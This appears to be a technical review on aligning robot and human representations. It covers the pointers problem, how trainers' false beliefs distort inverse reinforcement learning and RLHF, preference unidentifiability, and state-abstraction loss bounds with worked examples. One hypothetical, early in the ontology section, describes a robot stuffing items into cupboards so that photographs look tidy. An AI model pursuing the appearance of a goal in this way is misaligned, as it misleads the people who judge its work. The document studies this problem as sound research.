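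The researchers could make these measurements because they knew φ_H, usually from having written it themselves. Nobody can look up a real trainer's φ_H. Tucker and colleagues suggest a measure that doesn't require knowing it, which they call pragmatic alignment. One party encodes an input, the other has to classify it from the code alone, and then they swap roles. The score is the share of correct answers. In their studies with hundreds of online workers, people could interpret the codes well enough to work with the trained networks, and could draw codes that the networks classified correctly.

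This is a useful test of whether people understand a message, but it can miss small differences that don't change the answer. Success also doesn't show that people would have thought in those terms on their own. The researchers designed the codes themselves, for example by arranging handwritten digits like the keys on a phone.

Knowing only what someone's codes look like in general doesn't solve the problem either. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, trained a network to match another network's codes for handwritten digits. Without examples that paired an image with its code, the new network arranged its codes in a similar pattern but assigned them to the wrong digits. In the case they show, eight paired examples fixed this. With a human partner, the person has to provide such pairs.

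Another difficulty is that φ_H changes with the task. Someone sorting handwritten digits may care which digit each one is, or only whether it's odd or even. Someone who wants the robot to carry the mug cares about its tilt, but when the robot wipes the table, the mug is just something to move. Bobu and colleagues reply that for several tasks, φ_H should cover everything that matters for any of them, and that for several people, the robot can combine their representations, align with each person separately, or do both. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a small representation, because a robot that serves many tasks and people will always hold numbers that are irrelevant to the current task or person.

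The linear test is harder to defend as it stands. In the four-situation mug example, knowing both positions barely reduced the error compared with knowing the mug's alone, although a programmer could compute the distance from both in one line. Adding a constant to F lowers the errors to 0.4 with both positions and 0.5 with the mug's alone, but the difference is still small. If we allowed any function, however, raw observations would have no recovery error so long as they contained the information, and the test would no longer measure how easy that information is to recover. Bobu and colleagues present linearity as a proxy for simplicity and cite evidence that it's a good one. A more direct measure would be the number of labelled examples a given robot needs before it can predict φ_H in new situations. That number would depend on the learning method, but so does the difficulty of teaching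 a real robot.

### When a human concept has no counterpart

So far we have assumed that a good enough robot could recover φ_H. In AI alignment research, the general problem of finding the parts of a learner's model that correspond to a person's concepts is called ontology identification, but those parts may not exist. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why this matters for getting a machine to act on human values.

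He starts from the idea that people care about things they infer, such as other people, trees and cars, rather than what their senses register, such as light. He calls these things latent variables because they belong to a person's model of the world and the person can't observe them directly. People also want the things themselves to be in a good state. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied if the friend only looks happy.

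This is a problem for machines that learn from people's judgements. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person overlooks a genocide that hardly appears in the pictures, and the AI learns that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. Similarly, a household robot that learns tidiness from ratings of photographs might stuff everything into the cupboards. The alignment score has the same weakness, because φ_H(o_H) depends on what the person has observed, so a robot with a perfect score could share the owner's mistaken impression that the room is tidy.

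People could rank the robot's possible actions instead of their results. Wentworth points out that they would then have to predict the consequences, and that some actions may not fit their concepts at all. He doubts, for instance, that genetic engineering would have fit into premodern thinkers' picture of the world.

The hardest case is a concept that refers to nothing. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so a machine using it can't determine what would fulfil the wish. If some trainers praised Sophie, the cake-baking robot, to keep her in a good mood, the same problem arose, because Q-learning has no variable for mood.

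Wentworth doesn't think all concepts are like this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even a learner with very different concepts would have reason to notice it. The same is presumably true of mugs, laptops and doors, but it's less clear for "tidy" or "careful". His argument is about an idealised person who reasons perfectly from a causal model, and he reports no experiments. It shows that a concept can lack a counterpart, but not how often this happens with the concepts people use to teach robots.

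A commenter on Wentworth's post objects to looking for a general rule that matches one model to another. People have always had to cope with finding out that something they valued doesn't exist, and the commenter argues that an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled. If Sophie's trainer found out that she had no spirits to keep up, the trainer might stop the extra praise, or might decide that the point had been to keep her trying new things. These choices call for different rewards, and the robot can't find out which one the trainer would make just by comparing φ_H with φ_R.

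## How the difference distorts what the robot learns from people

A mismatch between φ_H and φ_R can mislead a robot that learns a reward from people, even when they are competent and sincere:

1. People's feedback depends on what they believe about the task, including what they get wrong.
2. The robot interprets the feedback as if the person's beliefs matched its own model.
3. When a false belief changes what someone does, the robot therefore attributes the change to what the person wants.

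Suppose the person who thought any key would open the locked house steers the robot to a blue key near the entrance. If the robot's model already specifies that only the red key works, the robot can explain the choice of a useless key only by inferring that the person values blue keys.

### A walk to the bakery

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the learner infer the person's reward and construal together. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, however far she has to walk. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she gets her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the city will conclude she prefers fast food.

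Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption. Let ζ be the path Alice took, R her reward and T the true transition probabilities. The learner computes

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where π with the subscripts R and T is the policy, good but slightly noisy, of someone who wants R and knows T. Rane and colleagues replace T with the transitions the person plans with, written T̃, and treat them as a second unknown:

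$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(R,\tilde T)\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose we watch Alice on three walks. On the first, both places are out in the open, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes for fast food. Suppose also that 95% of the time she takes the option that looks best to her, and that all four combinations in the table are equally likely at the start.

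| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

A robot that infers only the reward uses just the rows marked "yes" and becomes 95% sure that Alice prefers fast food. A robot that considers all four rows becomes 90% sure that she prefers the bakery. If Alice makes more courtyard walks, the reward-only robot will grow even more certain of the wrong answer.

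Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of inference in three gridworlds built from the notched blocks that Ho and colleagues had used to study old construals. The blocks represent buildings, the notches represent unlocked passages, and a pink and a yellow square represent the two places to get coffee. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preference and construal, in all three grids. The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and so reached pink in only one grid. The reward-only method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walkers understood notches, the two methods did equally well.

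The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% answered correctly, and at least 98% did in each of the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated with the joint method at 0.97 and with the reward-only method at 0.76.

Those correlations rest on four data points, and the hard case accounts for most of the difference. Even there, 30% of participants made the same mistake as the reward-only method. The instructions also helped participants a great deal by giving them the two assumptions built into the joint method: that walkers might overlook the notches, and that everyone goes to their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can allow for someone else's ignorance once they know what to look for, but not that they do so unprompted.

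The method also needs a list of possible construals. Rane and colleagues listed two, and they acknowledge that a hard-coded list like theirs wouldn't be enough in the real world. If a person may notice or overlook each of 20 details in a kitchen, there are more than a million possible construals.

### How much reward is at stake

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward a robot can lose by ignoring construals. It comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

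$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

The gap is the difference in real-task value between the policy a robot learns when it models the construal and the one it learns when it doesn't. |R|max is the size of the largest single-step reward or penalty. The last factor measures how wrong the person is about what actions do. For each state and action, we add up the differences between the true and believed probabilities of every possible next state, and take the largest of these totals.

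With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the fraction is 90. Suppose the person's worst mistake is to think that a step always succeeds when it fails 1% of the time. The difference is then 0.02, because the probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.01. The gap is therefore at most 90 × 0.02 = 1.8.

Alice's mistake is far bigger. She is certain the building would stop her, but she would certainly get through, so the difference is 2 and the limit is 180. No two policies in such a task can differ by more than 20, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 and a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −10, so the formula provides no information about Alice's case. It stops being useful once the difference reaches 0.22, which happens if the person misplaces 11 percentage points of probability for a single action. With γ = 0.99, it stops being useful if the person misplaces just one percentage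 point.

This limits the formula's use here, because construals leave out whole obstacles and passages. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, not its usual size, so it doesn't show that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, as Rane and colleagues take it to. Viano and colleagues also had in mind a demonstrator who works in another environment, such as someone driving a car with different technical characteristics. Alice plans with a faulty picture of the city but walks through the real one, and Rane and colleagues apply the result to such cases without a separate proof. The formula is most useful for showing that tiny errors do little harm. The simulation in which the reward-only method got the walker's preference backwards is better evidence that large errors do harm.

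### Beliefs about slippery ground

The walkers in those grids were programs. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, IJCAI 2026) reports a randomized trial with 211 participants that tested whether real people's mistaken beliefs affect the feedback they give. According to the paper, researchers had largely assumed that they do.

Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid full of holes. A text, assigned at random, told them either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Both versions described the ground without recommending a route. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge of the holes, and gave feedback in three games:

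- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie's plan and forced a new one.

The researchers scored how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground. The goal and penalties stayed the same throughout.

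People who read that the ground was stable rated slipping as much less likely, and people who gave lower ratings favoured routes that suit stable ground. The indirect effect, which is the part of the text's influence that passes through these ratings, averaged −0.460 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.649 to −0.283), where the minus sign means that the reassuring text moved feedback towards the routes for stable ground. The effect was −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) among participants who saw pictures of dry grass and −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) among those who saw ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that it differed between comparisons, corrections and interventions, so switching to another kind of feedback probably won't solve the problem.

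Suppose a robot has a correct model of the ground as stable, and someone drags its route well away from the holes. The detour adds steps and avoids no danger. The robot can explain it only by inferring that the person dislikes the squares along the edge or prefers longer routes, and it may then take detours in places where nobody expects it to slip. Shaheen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring a person's false beliefs could lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. No robot learned from the feedback in the trial, so the trial didn't measure how much damage the distorted feedback would do.

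Shaheen and colleagues randomly assigned the texts but not participants' beliefs. A cautious person might rate slipping as likely and also prefer a wide margin for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for the ratings and routes participants gave before reading the text, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The ratings also accounted for only part of the text's total effect, just over half in the grass group and a third in the ice group. The rest may be because a single five-point question captured people's beliefs poorly, or because some participants took the text as a hint about what to do.

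The sample was also narrow. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and nearly all had ties to Arizona State University. The texts were blunter than most real misunderstandings. The researchers also chose not to show Elfie walking, because watching her could have changed participants' beliefs during the study. A real trainer would usually see the robot move and might notice that it doesn't slip. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious trainer may never let the robot near the edge and therefore may never find this out.

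### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Trainers also have beliefs about how skilled the robot is. Suppose overtaking a slow truck is worth 1 for the time saved if it succeeds, and -10 if the car crashes. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. Someone who thinks the car will crash one time in five will prefer it to wait, and someone who trusts it completely will prefer it to overtake, although both want the same things.

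Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into a model of how people compare two trajectories. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their model, the probability of preferring a trajectory σ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here α measures how consistently the person chooses, and π_belief is the policy the person expects the robot to follow after training. A is the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, both computed for π_belief. An earlier model computes the advantage for the optimal policy instead, in effect assuming that people expect a perfect robot.

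The researchers tested this in a grid with cliffs. The simulated robot took a random action a fraction of the time, and a simulated trainer compared trajectories while assuming a level of randomness that was either correct or incorrect. The table shows the average total reward after training.

| Randomness the trainer assumed | Robot never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
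|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the robot that acted randomly 10% of the time, which did better with a trainer who thought it was perfect. Assuming a perfect robot did fairly little harm even when the robot was clumsy, worsening results by about 0.4 and 1.1 compared with correct beliefs. Underrating the perfect robot worsened its results by at least 4.4. The results support the general point that a trainer's beliefs about the robot's skill matter, but in this grid underestimating the robot did more harm than overestimating it.

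Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if the trainer's belief about a single Q-value differs by δ from the belief that would lead to the best training result, the robot loses at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 5 when δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. A refined version multiplies this limit by the share of time the trained robot spends in the state that Q-value applies to, counting earlier steps more heavily. If that share is 1%, the limit falls to 0.05. The proof assumes noise-free comparisons and a robot that can store a separate action for every state.

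In their study, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. The group that had seen the crashes made more cautious choices than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 people recruited, and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

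This influence can be welcome, since a trainer who accurately believes a car is clumsy should be more cautious. But if the learner treats that caution as a dislike of speed, the car will keep waiting behind trucks after its driving has improved. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing trainers representative clips of what the robot currently does before asking for their preferences.

### Can beliefs and preferences be told apart?

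A robot doing joint inference has to decide whether someone has a false belief or an unusual preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell which from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how the person acts on the reward, including biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's policy π looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

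Such a pair exists for every possible reward, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not give the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One such explanation of Alice's walks is that she wants nothing and just happens to walk this way. Another is that her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also gives an explanation whose program is about as long. If Alice loves the bakery and plans well with an incomplete picture of the city, her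 walks fit equally well with the claim that she hates the bakery and plans to get what she hates.

The joint method avoids this only because it allows so few possibilities. In it, the walker prefers pink or yellow, notices the notches or doesn't, and plans well with whatever they notice. If we allow one more belief, Alice's three walks become ambiguous again, because she may prefer fast food and have thought on the first walk that the fast-food place was closed.

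Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A robot needs such assumptions too. The assumption that people plan sensibly given what they have noticed works well for someone crossing a city, but less well for the people in the maze experiments who ignored useful notches out of habit.

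The robot could also ask people what they believe. Shaheen and colleagues found out what participants believed about slipping by having them rate it. Strictly speaking, the proof also covers answers, because answering is behaviour. But assuming that people answer factual questions honestly is a much weaker assumption than assuming that they know everything relevant to their plans.

Viano and colleagues try to make the robot robust to a mismatch between the demonstrator's transitions and its own, without finding out what the demonstrator believed. Their learner trains against an imaginary opponent that can disturb the transitions by up to a set amount. In simulations with such a mismatch, it performed more stably than the standard method. A robot trained this way may cope better with the mismatch, but it still won't learn what the demonstrator would have preferred, such as Alice's preference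 for the bakery.

### Finding out what someone overlooks

Another way to make the problem solvable is to fix one of the unknowns. Banerjee and colleagues assume the robot already knows the driver's reward and infer only what the driver tends to ignore. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and estimated those habits from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but worse for parked cars. In their model, the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers mostly pay attention to any that matter, even if they tend to ignore parked cars. That tendency therefore has little effect on their driving and is hard to estimate from it.

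They also checked whether a standard learner could explain a driver's blindness to ice as a preference. They gave the learner the true reward and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice between cones, as well as the levels of noise and discounting. The original driver used two such patches about equally often. The fitted policy used the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Unlike Alice's false belief, this one produced behaviour that none of the available rewards could reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that a wider choice of rewards might have fitted better.

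*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring from someone's actions which features of a situation they can't perceive. The method uses the full state, the optimal policy and a record of which actions were mistakes. It estimates how likely the mistakes are to come from blind spots, which produce errors that follow a pattern, or from carelessness, which produces errors anywhere. In a grid where a simulated agent couldn't tell red objects from green, the method assigned 70% probability to exactly the right blind spot after observing 100 actions.

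They also had people cook 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were mistakes, but only 7% came from confusing the two ingredients. The method had to work out which ingredient locations a person couldn't identify. With up to three out of 14, there were 470 possibilities. It found the exact answer about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. When the researchers fixed the rate of carelessness at 1%, the method did much worse because it mistook carelessness for more blind spots. They acknowledge that with enough noise, the data may fit either explanation.

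These two methods require a lot of knowledge in advance. If a robot already has the optimal policy, it doesn't need a trainer to teach it the task, though it could use such a method to find out what the trainer is missing. A robot still learning what people want can't yet tell which of their actions are mistakes.

### When nothing the robot knows explains a correction

The robot may also lack a feature that matters to the person. The robot that carried the coffee mug, for example, had no feature for laptops. Suppose its owner keeps pushing the arm away from the laptop, which makes the path longer and leaves the mug's tilt unchanged. If the robot can interpret these pushes only through the features it has, it may infer that the owner likes long paths.

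*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses this case. Tracking uncertainty isn't enough, because the robot still only judges which of its hypotheses is right, and they may all be wrong. The paper proposes a method in which the robot also estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person did, and learns less from that input if none does. The paper applies the method to a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

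The size of the effect depends on β, the reliability in the formula for how people choose. Suppose the robot is undecided whether its owner likes long or short paths, and the pushed path is one unit of reward better under the first hypothesis and one unit worse under the second. With β = 3, a single push raises the robot's confidence that the owner likes long paths from 50% to 95%. But someone who only wanted a longer path would have no reason to push away from the laptop every time. If the robot detects that path length explains the pushes poorly and lowers β to 0.1, the same push raises its confidence only to 52%. The robot still learns nothing about laptops, but it avoids learning a false preference and has a reason to ask its owner to teach it the missing feature.

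A poor fit, like a poor alignment score, isn't enough to tell whether the robot or its owner should change, since the owner may have pushed the arm because of a false belief. The check also misses some misunderstandings. Alice's courtyard walks fit a preference for fast food very well, so a robot that relied on this check would have no reason to doubt its conclusion.

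## When an abstraction loses what a good policy needs

A robot with no feature for laptops can't learn to keep away from them, but most of what a robot leaves out does no harm. It can carry a mug well without recording the colour of the walls. Whether an omission matters depends on the task's rewards and the effects of the robot's actions. The theory of state abstraction gives conditions under which an omission is safe, and they apply whether an engineer or someone else chose what to leave out.

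### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each fully detailed state, called a ground state, to an abstract state. There are usually fewer abstract states, so φ merges some ground states, and a policy over abstract states has to treat merged states alike. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. A robot in the hallway has two coordinates, but only its distance from the exit affects what it should do. If the hallway is 10 squares long and 4 wide, dropping the other coordinate reduces 40 states to 10. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) note in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often use abstraction this way when they have little data.

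To plan with abstract states, the robot needs to know what its actions do in them, and merged states may behave differently. Suppose a push opens a door 90% of the time when the wood is dry and 10% of the time when damp has swollen it. If φ drops the dampness, how often does a push open the door? The usual answer is a weighted average. Each ground state s has a weight w(s), and the weights within an abstract state add up to 1. For abstract states x and y, the abstract rewards and transitions are then

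$$\bar R(x,a)=\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=x}w(s)\,R(s,a),\qquad \bar T(y\mid x,a)=\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=x}w(s)\,P(s,a,y)$$

where P(s, a, y) is the probability that action a leads from s to any of the ground states merged into y. Together with the original actions and discount factor, these define the abstract MDP. With equal weights, the door opens 50% of the time. With three quarters of the weight on dry wood, it opens 70% of the time.

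Neither figure is right on any particular day. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues point out in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* that values computed from such averages are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true values. The abstract MDP also ignores what the robot could learn from its own history. If dry and damp days are equally common and a push has just failed, the wood is probably swollen, and the next push has only an 18% chance of working. The abstract MDP still gives a 50% chance.

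The choice of weights therefore matters. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) identifies benefits to weighting merged states by how often an appropriate policy visits them in the long run.

The value loss of an abstraction is the expected reward the robot gives up by following the best policy over abstract states instead of the best policy over ground states:

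$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s_0)\big]$$

Here V* is the value of the optimal policy, s₀ is the starting state, and the minimum covers every policy over abstract states. A value loss of zero means that some policy over abstract states is as good as the optimal policy. Abel stresses that a robot can't learn a good policy that its abstract states can't express, and that it may not find one even when they can.

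### Five standards for treating states as the same

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted abstractions into five classes by what merged states must have in common. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the main results. The table lists the classes from strictest to loosest. An abstraction that meets one row's condition also meets the conditions in every row below it, so lower rows allow more merging.

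| Class | What merged states must share | Is the best policy for the abstract MDP optimal in the real task? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | The reward for each action and the probability of reaching each abstract state | Yes | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The Q-value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The Q-value of each action under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
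| φ_a* | An optimal action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| φ_π* | An optimal action | Not always | Not always |

Two rooms that differ only in the colour of their walls satisfy the strictest condition. States can fail it but satisfy the next one if, for example, an action leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 in one state and an even chance of 1 or nothing in the other. The outcomes differ, but the expected reward is the same whatever the robot's policy. φ_Q* only requires the expected reward to match when the robot behaves optimally after the action. Two equally long corridors can then be treated as the same even if one passes a staircase further along, because an optimal robot wouldn't fall down it.

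Walsh and colleagues use a grid world that separates the last three classes. Its states have four variables: the robot's X and Y position, a colour and a counter. Two of the actions are not worth taking. One changes the colour and carries a penalty that increases with the colour's current number. The other changes the counter and carries a fixed penalty.

- φ_Q* can drop the counter, but it has to keep the colour, which affects how bad one of the bad actions is.
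- φ_a* can drop the colour too, because it only requires the value of the best action to match.
- φ_π* can also drop Y, which affects how much reward the robot can get but not which action is best.

With ten colours and ten counts, the full description has 100 versions of every position. φ_Q* reduces these to ten and φ_a* to one. φ_π* shrinks the description the most, but a robot that plans with X alone ends up with a suboptimal policy.

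In Q-learning with an abstraction, the robot keeps one value estimate for each pair of an abstract state and an action, and experience in any of the merged ground states updates that same estimate. Under φ_a*, the estimate for a bad action averages over states in which that action is bad to different degrees, so it can keep shifting as the robot changes which of those states it visits. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates settle if the robot's behaviour stays fixed. Either way, the best action still has the highest estimate, because its value is the same in all the merged states.

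### A variable that looks irrelevant

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, by Jong and Stone (2005), shows how the coarsest class can fail. They call a variable "policy irrelevant" if a single action is optimal whatever the variable's value. In their example, the robot acts twice, choosing A or B each time.

| First action | Reward | Leads to | Reward for A there | Reward for B there |
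|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Room 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | Room 2 | 0 | 1 |

The robot does best by choosing A first, for a total of 3. B is an optimal second action in either room. The room is policy irrelevant because the robot can follow the policy "A, then B" without information about which room it is in.

If the two rooms are merged into one abstract state, that state has a single value v, which depends on the weights. From the start, A appears to be worth 0 + v and B 1 + v, so B looks better by 1 whatever the weights are and however much data the robot collects. The robot therefore chooses B twice and earns 2 instead of 3.

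This abstraction has a value loss of zero because "A, then B" is still available. But the robot can't discover that this policy is better, because the abstraction erases the difference between the rooms that makes A worth choosing. φ_a* would not merge the rooms, since they are worth 3 and 1. Jong and Stone credit McCallum's 1995 thesis with the general point that the distinctions needed to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

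The same gap affects what people leave out. Asking whether someone would change their plan if told about a missing detail only tests whether the same action remains best. A person who knows the house could truthfully say that the room doesn't affect the second action, and leave it out of the description. A robot that copied the person's two actions would do well, but one that used the same description for Q-learning would not. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work under φ_π*, because it compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Here, "A, then B" earns 3 and "B, then B" earns 2.

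### States that are nearly alike

Two real situations are hardly ever identical. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore asked what happens if we merge states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most a small amount ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the abstract MDP loses at most

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

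in any ground state s. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over merged states puts a Q-value off by at most ε. But a Q-value also includes the discounted value of the next abstract state, which has its own error. The errors add up to ε + γε + γ²ε and so on, which is ε/(1 − γ).
2. The best action may look worse than it is by that amount, and another action may look better than it is by the same amount. A single wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
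3. The robot may make such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in an abstract Q-value | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest loss from a single choice | 0.2 | 2 |
| Largest total loss | 2 | 200 |
| Highest value possible in any task | 10 | 100 |

With γ = 0.9, the robot loses at most a fifth of the highest possible value. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a maximum loss of 200, but the highest possible value is only 100, so it guarantees nothing. The formula stops being useful once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The further ahead the robot has to look, the more closely merged states have to match for the guarantee to be useful.

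Abel and colleagues tried this kind of merging in five small simulated tasks with γ = 0.95, where the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.025. Their illustrations of merged tasks use ε = 0.03 for a taxi problem and ε = 0.5 for three others. At ε = 0.5, the bound on the loss is 400, but the largest possible loss is 20. If merging works at such settings, it's because of the task's structure, and we can't use the bound to identify which tasks have that structure.

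### Leaving out the battery

In the locked house, the person's description merges states that have different optimal actions. A robot with a charge should go to the door, and one without should go to the dock. This is aliasing, which none of the five classes allows.

A smaller version of the task shows how aliasing can reduce reward. A robot stands at a junction with an empty battery. It can go to the charger and back, or to the door. Each trip counts as one leg, and each leg multiplies later rewards by 0.9. The robot receives a reward of 1 for passing the door with a charge, but if it arrives without one, it gets stuck there with no reward.

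When the description includes the battery level, the robot goes to the charger and then to the door, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If the description leaves out the battery, the junction looks the same before and after charging, so any fixed rule has to make the same choice both times. The robot then earns 0, either because it always goes to the door and gets stuck or because it always goes to the charger and moves back and forth forever.

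The robot can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that it picks the charger each time it is at the junction, C the value of being there charged, and U the value of being there with an empty battery. Then

$$C=0.9\,p\,C+0.9\,(1-p),\qquad U=0.9\,p\,C$$

Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives

$$U=\frac{0.81\,p\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2p + 0.9p² = 0, so the best p is about 0.76 and U is about 0.47. This robot still goes straight to the door 24% of the time and gets stuck. When it charges first, it makes an average of about three unnecessary trips back to the charger before it tries the door. Without the battery reading, the value loss is 0.81 if the robot must follow a fixed rule and 0.34 if it can randomise.

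Q-learning wouldn't even find the random policy. Its estimate for the door approaches 0.9 times the share of door trips the robot made while charged. The charger leads back to a junction that looks the same, so the charger's estimate approaches 0.9 times the larger of the two estimates. It therefore can't end up above the door's estimate. Once the robot has passed the door by luck, it prefers to go straight there and gets stuck. Planning in the abstract MDP has the same result. With equal weights on the charged and uncharged states, the estimated value of going to the door is 0.45, but the robot gets no reward.

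The robot can solve the problem with one bit of memory that records whether it has been to the charger. If it hasn't, it goes there, and otherwise it goes to the door. This brings the value back to 0.81 without a battery reading, because in this task the robot's history determines its charge.

Memory is a weaker substitute for reading the battery when the robot's history doesn't determine the charge. If the battery starts full half the time, a robot that can read it earns 0.855 on average, while a robot with only the memory bit does best by always charging first, which earns 0.81. If someone has unplugged the charger, the bit is wrong. Someone also has to realize that the robot should remember visits to the charger, which is difficult for a person who has never thought about the battery.

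### More detail can make the estimates worse

Splitting an abstract state can't increase the value loss, because the robot can still act the same way in both halves and so keeps every policy it had. But Tagorti and colleagues show that splitting can make the robot's estimates of value worse, so merging less isn't always the safer choice when in doubt.

One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, has 100 positions in a row and no discounting. At position 1, the task ends with no reward. At each position from 2 to 10, the robot moves to the next position. At each position from 11 to 100, it finishes and receives a reward of 1. Every position except the first is therefore worth 1.

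If we merge all 100 positions with equal weights, the abstract state has a value of 0.99, and the average error is 0.02. If we then split off positions 1 to 10, the larger group gets a value of exactly 1, which is correct. In the smaller group, one position ends with nothing, one leads to the larger group, and eight lead to other positions within the group. With equal weights, ending with nothing looks as likely as moving to the larger group, so the smaller group has a value of 0.5. The average error rises to 0.05.

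The construction has only one action, so the error can't affect the robot's behaviour, but it could if the row of positions were part of a larger task. A robot choosing between a sure reward of 0.8 and entering the row at position 5 would choose correctly with everything merged, but not after the split. Tagorti and colleagues also construct a task in which every way of splitting one group in two makes a more careful method, which computes upper and lower bounds on each value, perform worse. When each action has only one possible outcome, though, splitting never worsens those bounds.

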